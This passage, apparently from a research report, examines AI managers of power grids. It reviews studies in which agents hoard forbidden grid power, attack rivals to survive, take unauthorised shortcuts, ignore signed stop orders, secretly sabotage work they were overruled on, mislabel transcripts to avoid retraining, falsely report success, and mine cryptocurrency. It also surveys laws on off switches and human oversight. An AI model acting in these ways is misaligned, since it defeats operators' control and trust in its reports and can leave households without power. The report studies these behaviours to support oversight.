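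He also criticises a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training places no limits on behaviour in situations it didn't cover. He replies that capable models learn general concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, an AI manager that has followed orders to release resources in a hundred mild shortages will probably follow one in a deep shortage. But it has little to gain by refusing in a mild shortage, so its record would be weaker evidence of how it would act in a deep one than a hundred cases might seem to provide.

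Thorstad's conclusions are about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparable. He doubts that an agent would cause one after people had emphatically warned it not to, and compares such an agent to his dog, who sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. He doesn't expect even his opponents' critics to deny that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. His argument doesn't rule out ordinary disobedience like the dog's, such as an AI manager keeping a reservoir full against orders, perhaps because it sincerely expects the public to need the water more next month.

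How much his objection helps also depends on the kind of system. With conventional optimisation software, anyone who has the formula can check whether it gives weight to an official's wishes. A language model, having learned from human writing, may well give weight to a reasonable request, but researchers have to infer that weight from its behaviour. Chin cautions that the tests in which agents resisted shutdown were adversarial by design, not observations of ordinary use.

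## What have AI agents done when serving people cost them resources?

The theory of instrumental goals predicts that AI agents will tend to hoard resources, and researchers can test this. Very few have made agents choose between their own supply and people's. The closest test is DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in Mohammadi and Yavari's *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025).

### Tapping the hospitals' grid

Four copies of the same language model play a game in which they have to survive for 13 turns. Each copy loses one unit of power per turn and drops out when it has none left. It can draw on a shared battery, give power to another copy, or go to an access point and tap an outside grid, which yields 10 units at once. The prompt states that this grid "powers human hospitals and homes" and that tapping it is forbidden and a major ethical violation. In the scarce version of the game, all four copies survive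 if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the two richer versions, each copy starts with enough power to last all 13 turns.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never drew power from the grid. The four copies of Qwen-2.5-72B drew from it 19.7 times per run on average when power was plentiful, and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five models and had little effect on the other six.

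Most of this tapping wasn't needed for survival. In the scarce version, one tap each would have kept all four copies alive to the end, so Qwen tapped about eight times as often as it needed to. Its 31.3 taps brought in 313 units, when four copies can use only 52 in 13 turns. In the richest version, it took nearly 200 units it had no use for. The agents may have been stockpiling against a danger they overestimated, or may just have kept repeating the action with the biggest number attached. Only about half the agents that respected the ban survived. They could all have lived by sharing the battery, but agents of every kind almost never gave each other power.

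An agent that takes what it shouldn't may be trying to preserve itself, pursuing its assigned task too hard, misunderstanding the situation, or playing the part that the prompt seems to call for. DECIDE-SIM can't separate the first two explanations because the assigned task was to stay alive, so an agent that tapped the grid broke one instruction to follow another. An AI manager's task would be to keep a city supplied, and the game doesn't show whether it would also break rules to keep itself running. The setting was also plainly fictional, and companies have since released several generations of newer models.

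Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a remedy they call simulated guilt. Each tap raised a counter, and once the counter was high enough, the simulation added a sentence to the agent's next input saying that the agent felt guilty and wanted to put things right. Under scarcity, this cut the share of survived turns on which copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped from 69 percent to 15 percent. The paper calls this a 54 percent reduction, but it is a drop of 54 percentage points, or 78 percent.

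The fairer comparison is with an agent that simply has the same moral and emotional directions in its prompt from the start.

| Average taps per run | Written instruction | Simulated guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, power scarce | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, power scarce | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, power plentiful | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, power plentiful | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Simulated guilt was much better in only one of these four cases, and the written instruction did better for both models when power was plentiful. Some agents with the written instruction planned to tap the grid first and make amends afterwards. But simulated guilt starts only after an agent taps the grid, when the hospitals have already lost power. A utility that could lock the connection would have little need for either method.

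### One sentence in the prompt

Small changes in wording can have large effects in tests like this. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side in a simulated world with very little energy left and none to find. Either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", it attacked in 16.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

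The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. In that case, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about one time in twelve. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it faded when the situation was presented as a game. The model may also have been continuing two different kinds of story, one about desperate survivors and one about players. However, replacing "attack and kill" with other phrases gave similar results in preliminary tests.

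Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the 2025 study in which models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This suggests that fictional tests may understate the danger, though at the time Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* later attributed the results mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the company's alignment training at the time used ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. If that is right, the 2025 results reflect how developers trained those models more than any general urge to survive.

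### When the permitted route is blocked

Newer tests are designed to resemble ordinary office work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could scale the service back and ask for more money, but it also had a tool for moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included using an account with a larger processor quota and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down.

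The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent. Together, these two models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, and no other model exceeded 6.5 percent.

The researchers also changed one condition at a time. The table shows the results for six of their eight versions, each run 210 times. They report the first and last counts directly, and the other counts are calculated from the percentage differences they give.

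| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Telling the agents that a lot was at stake made no difference, but they took the shortcut nine times as often when they had no permitted way to finish. They almost never took it when it didn't help, even with permission. This pattern fits task pursuit better than self-interest, because the agents had no use for the credits and processors outside the job. In 74 of the 83 cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed by reading the records, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened a document that set out the rule or a relevant limit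 before acting.

The blocked version is also the most like a power shortage, in which an AI manager can't meet its target by permitted means. In one such run, scaling back the cloud service still left a shortfall of 500 credits. An agent running GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. An agent running GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. On a grid, the first agent might supply its own customers from a hospital's reserve, while the second would tell the control room that it was 20 megawatts short.

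In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked. The samples are small, but the second measure would cost a utility almost nothing. An AI manager that can report failure has less reason to hide a shortage or solve it by taking someone else's electricity.

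Some agents also misreported what they had done. One said the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer, and others marked work as submitted when the official submission had failed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat these statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no coherent planning against the user. A false report of the reserve would still mislead control-room staff, whether or not the agent intended it to.

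The tasks were short and had no live users or lasting consequences. The 5.1 percent also depends on how many runs blocked the official route, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules at work.

### Orders to stop and hand over resources

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when an authorised person tells them to. They inserted an order to stop into records of agents working on software, then recorded what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, giving seven models six kinds of order at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from the trusted operator.

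| Source of the recorded work | Tests in which the model did not stop |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% |
| SWE-chat (real developers' sessions) | 1.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.5 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent on any of the three. Even a low rate matters on a system that receives many orders. If an agent had a 1.4 percent chance of ignoring each order, independently each time, it would have about an even chance of ignoring at least one order in a series of fifty.

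One of the six orders, which resembles a public emergency, told the agent that a production system had failed, that the agent's task was losing priority and that the response to the failure needed its resources. The seven models disobeyed this order in 6.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests and 2.4 percent of the tests based on real developers' sessions, though Kimi K3 disobeyed it in 7.4 percent of the session-based tests. The seven models disobeyed least often when the order said that the team that had requested the work had cancelled it. A cancelled task leaves the agent with nothing to finish, so this also suggests that the agents disobeyed in order to finish their tasks.

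The agents mostly gave reasons related to the work or the order. In 38.6 percent of the disobedient responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the order suspicious, and in 22 percent it put the task first. Warning an agent that it had nearly used up its computing budget and ordering it to stop at once could have the opposite effect. Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry and apply a fix before the budget ran out. An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and about half of the disobedient responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

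In a smaller set of tests without the signature check, Claude Fable 5's disobedience on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23 percent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 percent. Many of these agents may have been right to be wary, since a stranger could have written the order. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised orders to stop in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. A grid agent that obeyed anyone's order to stop would be as dangerous as one that ignored all such orders, because an attacker could switch it off during a shortage.

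In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the disobedient responses came after the agent had checked the order's signature and learned that the order was genuine, so doubt about who sent it can't explain those responses. On the two benchmarks, most agents that disobeyed kept working without announcing a refusal, so staff who waited for an AI manager to object would miss most of its disobedience.

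These tests looked fairly realistic. Two other models rated the developers' sessions about as likely to be tests as a set of transcripts from real use. But the agents had no chance to prevent the order from arriving. An agent that talked its operator out of giving the order would have scored perfectly, and Clark expects that kind of manipulation from a system with settled goals. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the instructions, not goals that a model might have picked up in training.

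### Agents that disagree with an order

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for scenarios in which current models behave badly, then ran each agent scenario 20 times per model. The rates therefore show that a behaviour recurs in a scenario built to produce it, but they don't rank models fairly. None of the scenarios involves a shortage, but they show what some agents do after people overrule them. An AI manager is in the same position when it receives a public mandate that it would score as a loss.

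In one scenario, an agent works for a team that is about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Earlier messages show the agent objecting and the project leader overruling it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it made the procedure ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

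This looks less like task pursuit than the shortcuts did, because the agent worked against its task, but it may not be self-interest either. The scenario presented the earlier objections as the agent's own words, so a model staying in character would keep objecting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly interfered only slightly more often in those runs than in the others.

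In a more tightly controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues had models read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and label the refusal as compliant or non-compliant. In one condition, they said that developers would use the "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of its answers. When told that developers would use the "compliant" transcripts for this instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. The effect was much smaller in models from other companies, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

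A grid operator relies on its AI manager for facts as well as actions. If the system expected officials to empty a reserve it judged important, the same tendency could lead it to underreport the reserve. A stricter definition of the two labels cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, but the model then mostly refused to give a proper label. For a utility, an open refusal is much better than a wrong figure, because staff can read the meter themselves.

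Another scenario shows that agents can be too obedient. A company founder asks an agent to help close his business and hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The agents that hid evidence took nothing for themselves and were serving the person in charge. An infrastructure owner who wanted an embarrassing entry removed from its outage records might get the same help. The conflict with the government would then come from the owner's commercial interest, and an AI manager could make it worse even without any goals of its own.

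### Outside invented scenarios

Some agents have misused resources without being given a scripted scenario. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents using Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5 on real servers for two weeks. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and control over their machines. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail, and the reported failures included "uncontrolled resource consumption".

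The researchers deliberately tried to trap the agents in endless loops, so this wasn't spontaneous hoarding. The agents also carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful, and their owners paid for the computing. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, then claimed the secret was gone when the message was still in the online mailbox. An agent trying to gather resources probably wouldn't have cut off its own email. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of common sense about consequences, which counts as confusion. They also expected the agents to use scheduled tasks to work towards goals by themselves, but the agents rarely did, and kept asking people for instructions even when told to act alone. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

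*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more troubling case, in which a team using Alibaba's cloud trained an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning on software tasks. The cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept coming back, and their times matched the agent's tool use. The agent had diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, and had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

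Nobody had asked for either, and the tasks didn't require them. This is the closest of these cases to an agent taking resources for itself, and it happened on real equipment at the owner's expense. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. That term may be too strong, since mining coins doesn't help an agent pass a software test. Mining would make sense as a plan only if the agent expected to spend the money, and the paper describes no such plan. The agent may instead have stumbled on mining while trying out commands, because mining programs are common in the material that language models learn from. The paper doesn't report how much computing power the agent diverted or who would have received the coins, and either fact would help to decide between these explanations.

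Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, at least three of them during tests of hacking ability. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. These incidents involved access rather than scarce resources, but as with the mining, the people running the agents didn't notice them. At Alibaba, a firewall separate from the training system raised the alarm, and the equivalent on a grid would be a meter that the AI manager can't adjust.

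None of these agents ran a grid, and most were language models working on software. The agent in Xinchang that stopped hydropower units learned by reinforcement learning, like ROME, but it probably chooses from a short list of commands and can't invent a use for spare power. The assistant in Hangzhou proposes plans that people carry out. The rates at which coding agents ignore orders don't show how often either system would, and good behaviour in a coding test wouldn't show that either system is safe. A utility could learn more from its own records by counting how often its system was ordered to release power, how often it complied, and how often its reports matched the meter readings.

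## What do law and official guidance require of AI that runs infrastructure?

If an AI manager ignores an order to release power, control room staff can still deliver the power as long as they can switch the system off and run the grid without it. A 2025 bill in Montana would have required both abilities, but the law the state passed a few months later requires neither.

### How Montana dropped the off switch

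The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) is mostly about a "right to compute", which limits the government's power to restrict how people own and use computers. One section covers AI that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure. An earlier version of that section would have required anyone using such a system to be able to disable its control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to have a tested plan for running the facility without the AI. Before the bill passed, the legislature replaced both requirements with a duty to write a policy.

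| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Any machine-learning system that controls a critical facility | Only "critical" AI, which makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" |
| Switching off | The user must be able to disable the AI and return to human control | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | A fallback mechanism and a plan to continue operations | No requirement |
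| Risk management policy | Implement it, test it and review it every year | Develop a reasonable one after deployment |

The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is two sentences long. It requires a company to write a risk management policy after deploying an AI system to run infrastructure, but sets no deadline, so the company can start using the system before considering its risks. The company must consider a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST, but doesn't have to follow the framework, test the policy or show the policy to a regulator. A plan prepared for federal purposes also counts. The section cites ISO/IEC 4200, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems.

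One argument for the looser duty is that switching off an AI manager during a shortage could itself cause a blackout, and even the original bill required users to take such disruption into account. A company that takes the NIST framework seriously would also probably install an off switch without being required to, and a court might find a policy without one unreasonable. But the court would probably rule only after an accident, and the original bill would have mattered most for companies that install a switch only if they have to.

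Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) narrows the duty further because it never defines a "consequential decision". Choosing which district loses power is surely one in ordinary English, but the law exempts AI that does preparatory work for such a decision, so a model that forecasts the shortage is probably exempt. The law also exempts technology that makes recommendations in natural language, provided that an acceptable-use policy bans unlawful content. A chatbot that told a Montana control room which district to cut off could therefore be exempt even if the staff always followed its recommendations.

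In a shortage, the right to compute may matter more. Under Montana's law, any government restriction on lawful computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to a law, in which the government has to prove its case. Suppose a Montana city required data centres to shut down before any home lost heating. An owner could challenge the rule as a restriction on computing. The city would have a strong case, because keeping people from freezing is a compelling interest. But the owner might still win by showing that a milder measure, such as a 40 percent cut, would have kept the homes heated.

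The bill that became the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would, as introduced, have made it easier to defend a rule requiring an off switch for an AI-controlled facility. Its list of compelling interests included making sure that people could shut down such a facility and return it to human control. The enacted version lists only making sure that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so a state agency could still argue for requiring an off switch, but it would have to establish the compelling interest itself.

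Supporters often describe Montana's bill as it stood before the legislature amended it. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which urges Michigan to pass a similar law, says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review of risks. The same mistake appears in westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, a report on the signing, and in the Palmetto Promise Institute's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* Legislators who rely on these accounts could copy Montana's law believing it contains a safeguard it lacks.

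### Copies in other states

The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats Montana's infrastructure section, including the misnumbered standard. The bill went to a House committee in January 2026.

Ohio's bill is somewhat stricter. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require the company to have a policy that conforms to a recognised framework, either before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The duty would cover AI that controls a critical facility, even if the AI does not meet Montana's test of a consequential decision. It would exempt systems that only do procedural or preparatory tasks or carry out decisions a person has already made. The bill also counts the reliable operation of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest, which would help a city defend a rule about shortages. A committee sent an amended version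 to the full House on 10 June 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*), but the House had not passed it by mid-August (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 392*).

The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) set no requirements for AI that runs infrastructure. It mentioned a risk management policy only as an example of something the state would have a compelling interest in requiring. The House passed the bill in March 2026, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that it ended in "interim study" and did not become law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee.

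New Hampshire's omission matches ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states. In Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*, critics describe the bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia as copies of this model. The Ohio and South Carolina bills aren't exact copies, because they kept an infrastructure duty that the model leaves out, but neither restored the off-switch requirement.

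### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made human control a legal requirement, but it has not yet taken effect. Most of the AI Act's obligations apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain other EU laws regulate, or its makers may intend it for one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act.

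One of those areas is critical infrastructure, where the annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

If an AI manager is high-risk, Article 14 requires its builders to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
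- stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it has decided;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is much closer to Montana's original bill than to its law, but it is weaker on the manual fallback. An AI manager can stop in a safe state, with every setting where it should be, and still leave the town unsafe because nobody in the building knows how to balance the grid by hand. A separate article on robustness mentions backup plans only as one possible way to comply.

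The duties were to apply to infrastructure from August 2026. That summer the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The earlier date applies to infrastructure on the annex's list. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most high-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private utility that installs an AI manager in the meantime might therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

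Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits AI agents badly. Its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. An AI manager that learns from every shortage would fit that assumption poorly, because its behavior would change after regulators had assessed it. Gardhouse and colleagues also think human oversight is an awkward requirement for a system meant to work largely without people.

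### Is sharing out electricity a safety function?

These rules apply to an AI that decides who goes without power only if it counts as a "safety component". The 2024 text defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Software that cuts demand to keep the grid from collapsing plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether software that only chooses where to make the cuts also qualifies.

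Suppose the freezing town splits the work so that ordinary relays guarantee a 20-megawatt cut in demand and the AI manager only picks which district loses power. If the AI crashes, the relays follow a fixed list and the grid survives. The owner could argue that the system isn't a safety component because its failure would endanger nobody. One reply is that a malfunction could black out the people most at risk from cold, and the definition covers dangers to people's health whether or not the grid is damaged. This reply seems stronger on a freezing night, but the owner's argument would be stronger in a mild autumn shortage, when a bad choice of district would be unfair but not dangerous.

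The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, make it less certain whether an AI manager that runs everyday grid dispatch counts as a safety component. They describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. The examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Read literally, this could exclude the AI manager, because a grid can't function without dispatch. A system that controls a data centre's fire alarms would then face stricter rules than one that decides which homes have heating. A court might well reject that reading, because recitals only help to interpret a law and can't override its definitions.

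Article 6 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. An example about load shedding would strongly influence national regulators, but it wouldn't bind the courts, and an owner with enough at stake could ask a court to decide.

The phrase "failure or malfunction" also fits the freezing town poorly, because the software there works as its builders intended. But if the system is high-risk for some other reason, such as its role in preventing a collapse, Article 9 requires its builders to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from its intended use, and to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. They would have to consider what happens in badly insulated houses when the power goes off. The Act doesn't address the choice between the two districts any more directly than this, and it leaves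 the builders to decide how to respond to what they find.

Advisory systems can also avoid the high-risk category. A provider can declare that a system on the annex's list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. Montana's law has four such exemptions, worded almost identically to the Act's. A European provider of a system like Hangzhou's dispatch assistant could claim that the system's plans only prepare for decisions by staff, although a regulator might disagree if staff nearly always followed them.

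As adopted, the Act exempts critical infrastructure from two provisions that would otherwise help a household in the old district. One requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. The other lets people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for an explanation. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that the Act does too little to make AI agents' decisions fair or to spread the agents' benefits equitably.

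### Advice from nine agencies

*Operational technology* is the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI with it: CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners include the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. They set out four principles for infrastructure owners:

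1. Understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them.
2. Consider whether a particular job needs AI at all.
3. Establish rules, responsibilities and tests for the system.
4. Build in oversight and a way to fail safely.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing a dam or a water works from hurting someone. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If cutting off heating in freezing weather is a safety decision, an owner who followed this advice wouldn't let a language model make it.

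The advice on fallback is more detailed than anything in Montana's original bill. Every process that relies on AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set the thresholds for switching in advance. For example, a utility might switch to its older software if the AI's demand forecast is wrong by more than 5 percent for an hour. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and staff should keep up the skills to run the equipment without it. Because some equipment now comes with AI features built in, owners should also negotiate purchase contracts that let them disable those features.

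CISA and its partners prefer that the control network send data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the network. An AI manager connected this way could advise the control room but couldn't open a breaker itself. CISA and its partners also want the system's logs to identify the AI separately from human users, so that investigators can tell who or what gave a command.

The agencies also warn that a supplier based abroad is subject to its own country's laws and may have to follow directions from its government that conflict with the interests of the business using its product. During a shortage, the supplier of a utility's AI manager could therefore be answering to a foreign government while the utility answers to its own.

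The guidance hardly mentions households. It includes an invented example of AI that predicts generator faults, in which the stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners. The measures of success are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and 10 percent better overall equipment effectiveness. These targets are sensible for a maintenance tool, but an owner who used the same template for an AI that shares out electricity could fill in every heading without asking which customers would lose power.

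The document is voluntary, so ignoring it does not by itself currently break any law. Under its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations. An insurer or a court could still use it as a benchmark for reasonable care, and a regulator could turn parts of it into binding rules.

### Oversight in California and rules for the grid itself

California's Senate Bill 833, introduced in 2025, proposed stronger oversight than Montana's original bill. When a state agency used AI to operate critical infrastructure, a person would have to monitor the system in real time and approve its plans and actions before it carried them out, with some exceptions. This would generally rule out closed-loop control. The bill covered state agencies, but most Californians buy their electricity from private utilities.

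Grid operators must meet binding reliability standards whether or not they use AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them, and a serious violation can bring a penalty of more than $1 million a day. One standard requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with certified people. A company therefore couldn't leave an AI manager alone in the control room, though the standard doesn't specify how much of the work the certified person must do.

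Another NERC standard affects who loses power in an emergency. It requires operators to have plans for load shedding that a person controls, and the plans must minimise the overlap between the circuits they would cut and those that serve critical users. If an AI manager picked the circuits, its owner would have to give it the list of critical users, preferably as a hard constraint. European grid rules from 2017 similarly give high-priority users special terms for disconnection and reconnection.

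Neither set of rules would determine which district loses supply in the freezing town, because both districts consist of ordinary homes. Unless a government or regulator has added people at risk from cold to the priority list, the operator is free to cut off the old district.

### Which rules decide who is served first?

The table groups the laws and guidance by what they govern. *Security* here means protection against attack, and *allocation* means deciding who gets supply in a shortage.

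| Instrument | Binding? | Safety | Security | Human oversight | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Through the company's own policy | Through the same policy | No | No |
| EU AI Act | For infrastructure, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 833, as proposed | A bill | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
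| NERC's reliability standards | Yes | Mainly the grid's stability | Yes | Partly | Protects critical users |

None of the four texts about AI specifies whom an AI manager should serve first. The freezing town's operator could write a risk policy, install a stop button, train the staff to use it and secure the network against attack, and the software would still choose the old district. Article 14 would let a dispatcher reverse that choice, but it doesn't specify that she should.

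Rankings of who gets power first may belong in electricity law rather than AI law. If a statute on AI required homes to come before data centres, a company could avoid it by going back to conventional software. A rule in electricity law, such as Britain's rota or the Texas provisions on large users, applies however the operator makes the decision. It also leaves the ranking to officials who know the grid, and they can change it without amending a general law on AI.

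Electricity law often doesn't fully rank which customers should lose power first. In Texas a utility may cut off new data centres before homes but doesn't have to, and the British code lets network operators use their discretion in the worst shortages. The drafters could leave these gaps because they expected experienced people to make the decisions during a shortage. An AI manager fills the gaps by following its objective, so whoever wrote that objective has in effect made the decision, perhaps years earlier and with no particular district in mind.

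## Can people in the control room keep the last word?

A dispatcher with a legal right to override an AI manager may be unable to use it. To save the old district in the freezing town, she has to notice that the software has chosen badly, understand the problem, have time to act, have the authority to act, and be able to run the grid without the software if necessary. If each of these five conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, an override would succeed only 59 percent of the time. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes a gap between nominal and effective control. They expect the gap to widen as people delegate more to fast, opaque systems.

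### Noticing and understanding a bad decision

When the software cuts off the old district, no alarm sounds, because nothing has broken. Demand falls by 20 MW, the grid stays up, and the screen shows the smallest possible number of customers without power. The dispatcher will see the danger only if she has information that the software doesn't use, such as how many people at risk from cold live in each district. CISA warns that staff who rely too much on AI can overlook safety information that it missed. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Adding alarms could make things worse, because false ones distract staff and lead to more mistakes.

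*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The same problem could arise in a control room if staff can accept an AI system's plan with one click but have to draft a new one if they reject it.

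Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Dispatchers probably resemble those experts more than the online workers. But most of the studies that found the bias involved predictions, which are hard to check, and decisions in a shortage often depend on a forecast.

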